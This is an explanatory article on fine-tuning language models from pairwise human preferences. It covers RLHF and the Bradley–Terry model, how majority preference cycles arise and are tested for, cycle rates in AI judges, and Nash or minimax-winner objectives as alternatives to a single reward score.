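# Fine-tuning language models on cyclic preferences: Nash and minimax-winner objectives

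## How language models learn from comparisons, and what a preference cycle is

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the one they like better. Developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. The standard method converts the picks into one score per answer, which ranks the answers from worst to best. But people's preferences may not fit a ranking. One majority can prefer answer A to answer B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. This is called a preference cycle.

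Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF), proposed to drop the score. Their method works directly from the comparisons and trains towards a way of answering that no other way beats on average. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium in game theory, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Other researchers call the same target a minimax winner, a von Neumann winner or, in voting theory, a maximal lottery.

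### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the text the model returns. The model builds a response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get different responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken at the step where it was drawn.

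For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities, sometimes a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a model that has had only its first training, on web text. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web pages about gambling law and plant breeders. A model that has gone through the later training stages answers in two sentences and stops.

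A pairwise comparison is one person's judgment between two responses to the same prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response is a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The labeler picks the first. This shows that the labeler preferred the first response to the second, but not that the first is correct.

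One reason to ask people for comparisons rather than scores is that they have trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found when they tried scores early in their work on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

With enough comparisons, one can estimate the preference probability P(y beats z), which is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers response y to response z.

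### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, and a program learns by trial and error to maximize it. In RLHF, human feedback defines the objective instead (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used RLHF on video games and simulated robots. Their judges compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues later applied the method to text.

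Most later work copies the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The method has three steps.

1. Labelers write good answers to some prompts (about 13,000 training prompts in the case of InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them. The result serves as the reference policy, the starting point for what follows.
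2. Labelers rank several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. They saw between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses to another 31,000 or so prompts get high scores.

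The recipe worked well. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. By 2026 the recipe had become one part of a longer process. Lambert describes leading models that go through many rounds of training, with a growing share of the computing power used for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Preference fine-tuning is still used for qualities a program can't check, such as tone, style and tact.

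The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves these probabilities the same. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the labelers' picks as probable as possible. The reward model is itself a language model that outputs a single number, so it can also score responses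 that no person has judged.

The third step maximises the following quantity:

(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy in training is π, the reference policy is π_ref, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. τ (tau) sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from π_ref. Many papers write β for τ, and a few define β inversely, so that a large β means a weak penalty.

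Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for using the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the scores mean little on other text. Finally, it keeps the writing coherent, which their labelers were not checking because they were judging style.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Zeng and colleagues derive from older work on how people choose:

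π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

The new policy multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. The policy hardly changes when τ is large, but when τ is small, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest score, even if it leads by very little.

The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual approach treats the disagreements as noisy readings of one shared truth and the labelers as interchangeable. That seems reasonable for a question of arithmetic. On a question of taste or values, though, the labelers may simply disagree, and then the score is the outcome of a vote, under a voting rule nobody chose, rather than an estimate of something they have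 in common.

### One hundred people and three responses

Suppose 100 people each rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt from best to worst. The people fall into four groups, and each person's ranking determines which response they would choose in any pairwise comparison.

| People | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 25 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
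| 35 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| 20 | B, A, C | B | B | A |
| **Total** | | **A 55, B 45** | **B 65, C 35** | **C 60, A 40** |

So P(A beats B) = 55%, P(B beats C) = 65% and P(C beats A) = 60%. This is a majority cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The cycle arises even though each of the hundred people has a consistent ranking of A, B and C.

The cycle is possible because the majorities consist of different people. The 55 people who prefer A to B are the ABC and CAB groups. The 65 who prefer B to C are the ABC, BCA and BAC groups. Only the 20 people with the ranking ABC are in both majorities, so only their two answers imply that they prefer A to C.

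A Condorcet winner is a response that beats each of the others in a majority vote. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described such cycles in the eighteenth century. There is no Condorcet winner here, since A loses to C, B loses to A and C loses to B. A majority will therefore prefer another response to whichever one a developer picks as the best.

No scores can reproduce this pattern. Under Bradley–Terry a response wins more than half the time only if its score is higher, so:

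- A beats B 55% of the time, which requires r(A) > r(B).
- B beats C 65% of the time, which requires r(B) > r(C), and therefore r(A) > r(C).
- C beats A 60% of the time, which requires r(C) > r(A), a contradiction.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) states the same obstacle in general form. Any rule under which the higher score wins more often fails in the same way, not just the logistic curve. More data or a bigger reward model would not help.

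When this happens, the pipeline still returns the scores that fit best. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores match each response's average win rate, even where they get individual match-ups wrong. If labelers see all three pairs equally often, B wins 55% of its comparisons on average, and A and C win 47.5% each. The fit therefore gives A and C equal scores and B a score about 0.2 higher. These scores imply that B beats A 55% of the time, when A actually beats B 55% of the time.

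Policy optimisation then enlarges the error. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the best policy gives B 38% with τ = 1, 58% with τ = 0.2, and 97% with τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.05, the model would almost always answer with B, although 55 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

Munos and colleagues also show that when no scores fit exactly, the best-fitting ones depend on which responses the labelers happened to see. B's lead therefore depends on which responses are compared, as well as on people's opinions. Suppose the model that supplies the pairs produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. C does well against A, which is now the most frequent opponent, so C gets the top score even though the hundred people's opinions haven't changed.

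### Where cycles come from

Cycles in comparison data have three possible sources, and they call for different responses from a developer.

One possible source of a cycle is a single person who chooses inconsistently. Munos and colleagues trace research on whether people do this to the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work. Lambert notes that a person's tastes can shift while labeling a long run of examples, even though training treats each label as independent of the last. Carelessness is less likely to cause cycles than it might seem. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their judges answered at random 10% of the time. Random answers at that rate would reduce a 55% majority to 54.5% but not reverse it. Mistakes can create a cycle only if they are biased in different directions on different pairs, or if the sample is small enough for a cycle to arise by chance.

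Cycles can also come from pooling different people's preferences, as with the hundred above. The smallest such case has three people, and Munos and colleagues construct one in which each person has a strict ranking and every majority in the cycle is two to one.

The remaining source of cycles is the combining of several criteria, which can happen even with a single judge. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles in human preferences to cases where different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose a judge cares about accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefers whichever response is better on two of the three. If the ranking from best to worst is ABC on accuracy, BCA on brevity and CAB on tone, the judge will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time, even when judging carefully. Three voters with these rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote. *Multiple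 latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the idea to choices made by language models. A model's choices may look incoherent in aggregate but come from several orderings, each of them coherent. This matters for training too, because many developers now use AI judges for some or all of their comparisons.

The preference probabilities are not enough to distinguish these sources, or even to determine which rankings people hold. If the hundred people were instead 30 who rank ABC, 25 BCA, 25 CAB, 10 BAC and 10 CBA, the three probabilities would still be 55%, 65% and 60%, but only 35 people would have B as their favourite, compared with 45 in the original population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a general result that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify their mix of preferences, and rankings of three or more responses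 are needed.

How often real judgments form cycles is an empirical question that is harder to settle than it sounds. Cycles raise two questions for training. The first is what to train towards when no response is best. One option is the maximal lottery, which is a distribution over responses rather than a single winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) finds that when no reward model fits the preferences and there is no Condorcet winner, the Nash solution spreads its probability over several responses. The second question is whether a model fine-tuned towards such a target still gives A, B and C a meaningful share of its answers, and whether those shares reflect how many people preferred each.

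## Testing whether the judgments are really cyclic

The cycle in the example is real because the hundred people are the whole population and each answers consistently. Practical datasets contain a limited number of fallible answers, so a cycle in them may be an accident. Training on pairwise preferences would reproduce an accidental cycle as readily as a real one. To tell the two apart, developers need more comparisons than they usually collect and an estimate of how many cycles noise alone would produce.

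### The procedure

1. Sample N responses to each prompt from the model.
2. Compare every pair, which makes 6 pairs for four responses and 45 for ten. Show each pair in both orders, because many judges favour a response for its position.
3. Repeat every comparison. To learn about a population, ask different people. To learn about one judge, ask that judge again.
4. Find the majority choice for each pair. Then count the cycles, and count the prompts that have no Condorcet winner.
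5. Fit a noisy judge with a single ranking to the same data, simulate its answers, and count again. The preferences are cyclic only if the real data contain clearly more cycles than the simulated data.

Step 4 only needs to check sets of three responses, because *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three if no pair is tied. The Condorcet count is separate because a prompt with a cycle may still have a Condorcet winner, although without ties a prompt with no winner always contains a cycle. For example, if all hundred people ranked a new response D first, A, B and C would still form a cycle, but a developer could ignore it and train towards D.

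### What noise produces on its own

A judge who has no preferences and flips a fair coin for every pair still produces a cycle in 25% of triples. The three pairs in a triple can come out in eight equally likely ways, and two of those are cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and the reverse).

A coin-flipping judge looks even more cyclic when we count prompts without a Condorcet winner. With ten responses, each has a 1/512 chance of winning all nine of its comparisons, so the chance that any response does is 10/512, or about 2%. The other 98% of prompts have no Condorcet winner. The share of prompts without a winner is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many responses each prompt had.

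A judge with real, transitive preferences also produces cycles. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Odds multiply in this model, so the odds of preferring A to C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. If the judge is asked once about each pair, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31, and gives the reverse cycle with probability 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69. Each is about 11%, so the judge's answers form a cycle about 22% of the time.

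Repeating the judgments distinguishes the cases. The table gives the chance that the majority choices form a cycle. In the last column, each judgment comes from a randomly chosen member of the hundred.

| Judgments per pair | Coin-flipper | Bradley–Terry judge | The hundred people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% | 28% |
| 11 | 25% | 10.5% | 42% |
| 101 | 25% | under 0.1% | 83% |

With one judgment per pair, the transitive judge and the cyclic population look almost the same. Even with eleven judgments per pair, the transitive judge still produces a cycle one time in ten. Most preference datasets have only one or a few judgments per pair, so a raw count of their cycles is very little evidence that the judgments are really cyclic.

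The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under Bradley–Terry, the two possible cycles are equally likely because the odds around any loop multiply to one. Among the hundred people, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A turns up 21% of the time, and its reverse 6%. Over many passes through the same three responses, a split this uneven is evidence against Bradley–Terry, even when the total rate of cycles looks ordinary.

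Repeating a comparison only averages out errors that vary from one attempt to the next. An AI judge running at temperature zero, where it always picks its most probable token, gives nearly the same answer every time. If a wrong answer creates a cycle, repeating the comparison won't remove it. Such a cycle is a real property of the judge, but it may be unrelated to the quality of the responses.

### Individual people

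The classic evidence that individuals choose in cycles comes from Tversky's 1969 paper, *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky offered students pairs of gambles in which slightly better odds came with a slightly smaller prize. Between neighbouring gambles, some students chose the larger prize because the odds looked much the same. Between the two extremes, they chose the better odds, which made their choices cyclic. Tversky had selected eight students out of eighteen because an earlier session suggested they would choose this way, and offered them each pair 20 times.

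The finding was weaker when tested against a noise baseline. Iverson and Falmagne re-analysed the data in 1985 with a corrected statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reports a similar experiment in which the choices of nearly all participants fitted a mixture of rankings. In such a mixture, a person has a consistent ranking at any moment, but that ranking can change.

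For three options, such a test can add up the percentages of answers that prefer A over B, B over C and C over A. Any ranking agrees with at most two of these preferences, so the total for any mixture of rankings is at most 200%. The total for the hundred people is 55 + 65 + 60 = 180%, and the total for a judge who cycles every time is 300%. A total above 200% proves that some answers did not come from a ranking, but a lower total does not rule this out.

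These experiments give little reason to expect many individual labelers to have cyclic preferences when their tastes are stable and they compare two options at a time. But the experiments used gambles, and two long chatbot answers differ in many more ways than two gambles do.

### Pooled human judgments

Pooling different people's judgments is the more likely source of cycles in human preferences, but common preference datasets are badly suited to finding them. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. It reports cycle rates for AI judges on this material, but not for the human judges.

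A count of cycles would be zero by construction for nearly all of the human data. Most of it comes from SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 treats comment A as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher vote score. Each comment has only one score, so these preferences cannot form a cycle. Another part comes from Chatbot Arena, where a user picks between two answers to a question, and a cycle needs at least three answers.

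InstructGPT-style datasets also can't show whether one person's judgments are cyclic, because comparisons drawn from a single ranking can't form a cycle. A cycle could appear only if several labelers ranked the same responses and someone pooled their rankings.

A proper test would need many people to compare the same pairs. Estimating a 55% majority to within five percentage points takes about 385 judgments per pair, so comparing all three pairs among three responses to one prompt takes about 1,150.

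Without such data, we can still make a rough guess at how often cycles occur. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* describes a simulation that divides a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produce a majority cycle. That would be the real rate if all divisions were equally likely, but some are surely likelier than others. People who broadly agree will produce fewer cycles, and a population split into a few blocs could produce more.

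People can disagree sharply on moral questions without producing a majority cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fitted a three-component mixture of rankings to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors sparing doctors, executives and other high-status people, and the remaining 15% follows neither pattern. If each component were a bloc of voters with a firm ranking, there would be no majority cycle, because the 59% bloc would win every vote. A cycle can occur only if no single ranking has a majority, as in the example of the hundred people, whose largest group is 35.

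### AI judges

AI judges are much easier to test, since a developer can put thousands of comparisons to them cheaply.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared responses from three models. It saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it assigned. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were cyclic on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed widely in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were cyclic on 20.9% to 22.9%, regardless of the differences in ability.

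GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rates are close to the 25% that random choice would produce. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell good responses from bad ones and that its biases therefore decided the outcome. GPT-4-Turbo's rates are far below 25%, but their pattern also fits noise, which produces more cycles when the options are nearly equal.

Xu and colleagues then compared 20 models by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, and found no cycles. When they showed each pair only once, in a random order, they found a few. The scarcity of cycles in these averages is reassuring for leaderboards, but less so for training, where the model answers one prompt at a time and a cycle on that prompt does not average out.

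Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on triples of long answers. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main analysis gives no noise baseline for these rates, and the right baseline depends on which triples the rates cover. They class a triple as untestable if the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, for example because B beats both A and C. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of all triples but in 50% of the testable ones. If the rates cover only testable triples, all three judges are much further from random than a comparison with 25% would suggest.

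In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller check with two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and responses. They varied the order of the responses and found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion one.

| Judge | Cyclic or intransitive | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
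| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the studies used different responses and different definitions. Within both Xu's and Tripathi's studies, though, the stronger judge has fewer cycles. Every judge in the table dates from 2025 or earlier, so judges from late 2026 may well do better on the same material.

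None of these three measurements includes step 5, the comparison with simulated noise, but *Multiple latent orderings*, from September 2026, does. It tested seven open-weight models on four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The models saw every pair in both orders and under four prompt wordings, several times each, with random letters as labels.

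The test checks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which include cycles but also other patterns. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least the higher of those two win rates. A judge must satisfy it if it has one score per item and its noise is independent from item to item. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, but they violate the condition, which requires A to beat C at least 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry would predict 90%.

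To get the noise baseline, the researchers scored each item by its average win rate and fitted the best increasing curve from score differences to choice probabilities. This is the closest a single ranking can come to the data without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and measured how far each fell short of the condition. The real data fell short by more in nearly every case. The excess remained within each combination of wording and order, so pooling does not explain it.

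Some of the violations are full cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Most of the excess is milder. Averaged over all triples, it ranges from almost nothing (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) to about nine percentage points (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas). The study establishes that one noisy ranking cannot describe these judges, but not how often they form majority cycles.

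The researchers attribute the violations to a mixture of coherent orderings. A statistical model with up to five orderings, using one at random for each answer, predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

This works better for some judges than for others. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fitted mixture shrinks to a single ordering, yet the noise test rejects a single ordering, with an excess of nearly eight points. The same mismatch occurs for Google's Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, with an excess of about three points. Something other than a mixture must explain those cases. The researchers say they cannot separate a mixture from noise that is correlated across items. A judge that weighs several criteria is another possible explanation.

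The factual tasks show that a hidden ordering does not always represent a point of view. In ranking 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violated the condition, compared with 5.7% overall. Populations are matters of fact, so the conflicting ranks reflect errors about Denver that were consistent enough to look like a different point of view.

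### The case for removing cycles

If cycles are mostly confusion, it makes sense to delete them before training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, built a filter to do that for the training data of AI judges. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare responses from 14 language models in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different answers. For each prompt they then did the following:

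1. Draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of every comparison, and arrows both ways for a tie.
2. Find the groups of responses in which one can travel from any response to any other along the arrows. Every cycle lies inside such a group.
3. Within each group, rank the responses by their number of wins, and count equal numbers as a tie.
4. Delete every comparison that disagrees with the new ranking.

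The filter removed about a fifth of the data. For each of five datasets, Yu and colleagues trained one small judge on the full data and another on the filtered data. On average, 64.3% of responses were caught in loops with the full data and 50.5% with the filtered data. Deleting a random fifth of the data instead had little effect.

Those percentages measure something different from the 4% to 23% in the table above. They count responses that belong to any loop among seven responses, and a tie can complete a loop. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, all three count. On this measure, judging by coin flip, with no ties, would put 96% of responses in loops. Qwen2.5-Max scores 68%.

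A judge trained on data without loops will naturally produce fewer loops, so agreement with people is a better test of whether the deleted comparisons were mistakes. That agreement rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on about 650 questions, a sample size that implies a sampling error of one to two points. There was also little room to improve, since human annotators agree with one another only 65.7% of the time on this benchmark. The result is weak support for the view that cycles are noise.

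Xu and colleagues offer somewhat better support. They had a judge compare every pair of models, fitted a single Bradley–Terry score to each model, and compared the resulting ranking with human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 96.4%, up from 95.0% with the usual method of comparing every model with one fixed opponent. So, at the level of whole models, averaging out the cycles brought the judge's ranking closer to the human one.

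Tripathi and colleagues found a likely cause of some of the noise. They rewrote the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its content. The judge's preference flipped about 35% of the time when it compared the responses directly, and 9% of the time when it scored them separately. In another test, the responses in each pair followed their instructions equally well. Judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time when they scored the responses separately. A judge that has to choose between equally good responses will choose by style, and different features of style may decide different pairs.

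Collecting scores for single responses instead of comparisons would not show whether the judgments are cyclic, because such scores can never form a cycle, whatever people think. Filtering can also hide a cycle. Applied to the majority choices of the hundred people, Yu's filter would count one win each for A, B and C, treat them as tied, and delete all three comparisons. The data would then no longer show that 65 people prefer B to C. That loss hardly matters on questions with a right answer, such as the population of Denver. On questions of taste or values, a developer should find out whether the cycle comes from a confused judge or from people who disagree before filtering it out.

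### What happens as responses multiply

Most of these rates concern three responses at a time, but a language model can produce an enormous number of responses to one prompt, and each new one creates more chances for a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* formalizes this as a theorem.

The theorem concerns a panel of m labelers, at least three, who each rank the same n responses. Every response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first place at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on down. This is the Luce model. The labelers draw their rankings independently, and all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds. Then:

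P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the panel size and the bounds, but not on n. The probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

When three equally weighted labelers rank three responses at random, their rankings form a cycle with probability 1/18. If the n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3), which approaches zero as n grows. This bound guarantees a 95% chance of a cycle only once there are 159 responses. The true probability rises faster, because triples that span different groups can also be cyclic.

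Nash training ends in a mixed policy when there is no Condorcet winner, and a second result gives the rate at which the probability of having one shrinks. With m labelers, that probability is proportional to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is 1/√n for three labelers and 1/n for any even number. The probability still goes to zero if some labelers rank however they like, as long as more than half of them follow the Luce model.

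The cycles in the theorem arise because the panel is small, so these results don't prove that reward models are hopeless. A Luce labeler ranks y above z with probability λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(z)), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A large population of Luce labelers therefore has no majority cycle, and a reward model can represent its preferences exactly. (If two weights are equal, the population is evenly split on that pair.)

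The transitive judge from earlier gives the same 60%, 60% and 69% if A, B and C have weights 2.25, 1.5 and 1. A panel of three people drawn from this population has a majority cycle about 4% of the time, and that figure falls towards zero as the panel grows. The theorem keeps the panel fixed while the number of responses grows, so there are more chances for an accidental cycle, and at least one becomes nearly certain.

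That is still worth knowing, because developers do work with small panels. If a handful of labelers ranked hundreds of responses to each prompt, their pooled votes would almost certainly contain cycles, whatever the wider population preferred. A method that fitted those cycles exactly would be fitting noise. In practice, though, labelers rank only a few responses, as the paper acknowledges.

The other assumptions, bounded weights and independence, fit some prompts better than others. Bounded weights mean that even the worst response has at least a fixed fraction of the best one's weight, however many responses there are. That is plausible for a thousand fluent versions of a condolence letter, but not for a question with one right answer, which people would still prefer to any of a thousand wrong ones. Independence is also doubtful, because under the Luce model two responses that differ by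 a comma can land far apart in someone's ranking. Real people would rank them side by side, and a cycle among such near-copies would matter little.

The theorem does not cover the hundred people either. Sampling more people would not remove their cycle, because it comes from groups with different rankings rather than from random variation around shared weights. Having several hundred people judge the same pairs would show how common such populations are.

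## Modelling preferences without a single score

Even if a developer has gathered enough judgments to know that the hundred people's cycle is real, training still needs a model of those judgments, because it will produce new responses that nobody has compared. As the example showed, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to cyclic data still returns scores, which follow the responses' average win rates.

### What a single score keeps

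In voting theory, a response's Borda score is its average win rate against the pool of responses that labelers compare. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century. If a Bradley–Terry model can give each response any score, the best fit to unlimited data ranks responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof.

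Fitting minimizes the average, over pairs y and z, of −P(y beats z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every response y, this gives:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher r.

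Among the hundred people, B has the highest Borda score. B is a defensible winner, since it is the favorite of 45 people and beats C easily. Borda scores reward broad acceptability, and Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that they push down polarizing responses and can favor bland ones.

The ranking's dependence on the pool is harder to defend. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose people are evenly split between two wordings of the same answer, and labelers compare every pair equally often. The table shows the sum of each response's chances of being preferred to each other response in the pool. With one wording of each answer, A's sum is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95.

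| Pool | A | B | C | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of each | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.95 | B |
| Three wordings of A | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.15 | C |
| Five wordings of B | 3.15 | 3.10 | 2.35 | A |

Any of the three responses can rank first even if no one's preferences change, because each gains when the pool contains more copies of the response it beats. A developer can delete exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to detect, and Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models get better at paraphrasing.

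Many developers also reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority label before they fit the scores. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Among the hundred people, A, B and C win one contest each, so they get the same score. Reinforcement learning then has no difference in reward to learn from, so the policy doesn't change.

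### Models that read both responses

A developer can avoid these problems with a model that takes the prompt and both responses, y and z, and outputs P(y beats z) directly. Munos and colleagues build NLHF on this kind of preference model.

The training is ordinary supervised learning with a cross-entropy loss. The model outputs a probability q that y wins. The loss is −log q if the labeler chose y, and −log(1 − q) if the labeler chose z. If a share p of people prefer y, the average loss is

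−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

and this is lowest at q = p. A pair that turns up more often counts for more in the total loss, but its own minimum stays at q = p. A preference model fitted to the hundred people can output 55%, 65% and 60%, and extra wordings of A would not change those numbers.

In practice, data is limited, so a preference model estimates rare pairs poorly and its output still depends somewhat on what the labelers saw. Munos and colleagues expect this dependence to be much weaker than in a reward model, though they don't measure it. If they are right, a developer who collects comparisons of new responses as the policy changes can keep training the same preference model. A reward model needs retraining from scratch, because its scores were relative to the old pool of responses.

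A prompted AI judge can replace this model or serve as its starting point. The developer shows a language model the prompt and two numbered responses, asks which is better, and compares the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. This needs no human comparisons, but the probabilities reflect the judge's confidence rather than the split among people. If 55 of the hundred people prefer A to B, the judge might correctly choose A but give it a probability of 99%. Errors like this would preserve the cycle but distort the sizes of the majorities, which affect the policy that Nash training produces. Fine-tuning the judge on human comparisons can bring its probabilities closer to the real shares.

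### Position bias and cost

Whichever response a judge reads first, the two probabilities for a pair should add up to one:

P(y beats z) + P(z beats y) = 1

This property is called antisymmetry. Bradley–Terry scores have it automatically, but the output of a model that takes both responses as input does not. Most language models process text from left to right, so the first response affects how the second is processed, but not the reverse. Developers usually shuffle the order of the responses in the training data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that shuffling helps but the output remains highly asymmetric.

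The log-odds of a preference with probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). In a Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference between the two responses' scores, and a 55% preference corresponds to log-odds of 0.2. Suppose a judge would prefer A to B with log-odds of 0.2, but adds 0.5 in favor of whichever response comes first. The judge then gives A a 67% chance of winning when A comes first and B a 57% chance when B comes first, so the two probabilities add up to 124% instead of 100%.

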